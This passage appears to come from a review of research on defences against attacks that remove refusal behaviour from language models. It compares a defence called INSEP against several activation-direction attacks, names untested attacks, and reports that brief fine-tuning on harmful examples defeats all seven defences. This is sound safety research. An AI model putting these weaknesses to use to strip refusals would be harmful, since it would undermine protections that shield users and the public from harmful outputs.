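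INSEP is closer to the defences that hid gradients, since it makes a common estimate uninformative. There is fairly good evidence that it does more than this. It held up against the alternative classifier's direction, an attack that removes many local directions (mean harm of 0.113 over the eight models), and, in one model, an attacker whose prompts came from a different collection. However, most attacks in the main comparison estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data.

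Wollschläger and colleagues optimised directions for their effect on undefended models' answers, but Brugere and colleagues did not test this attack on a model defended with INSEP. This is the most important missing experiment, because the attack doesn't need the difference in means, whereas every direction tested against INSEP so far came in some way from comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Brugere and colleagues also did not try the eight-round attack on INSEP, and their comparison leaves out DDO, which appeared after they had run their tests.

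Retraining is a separate threat, and both studies exclude it from their main tests. Brugere and colleagues ran one small check on Llama 3.2 1B, retraining each defended model on harmful examples for 100 steps. None of the seven defences offered much protection. INSEP's harm score rose to 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model, and the other six defences ended between 0.70 and 0.79.
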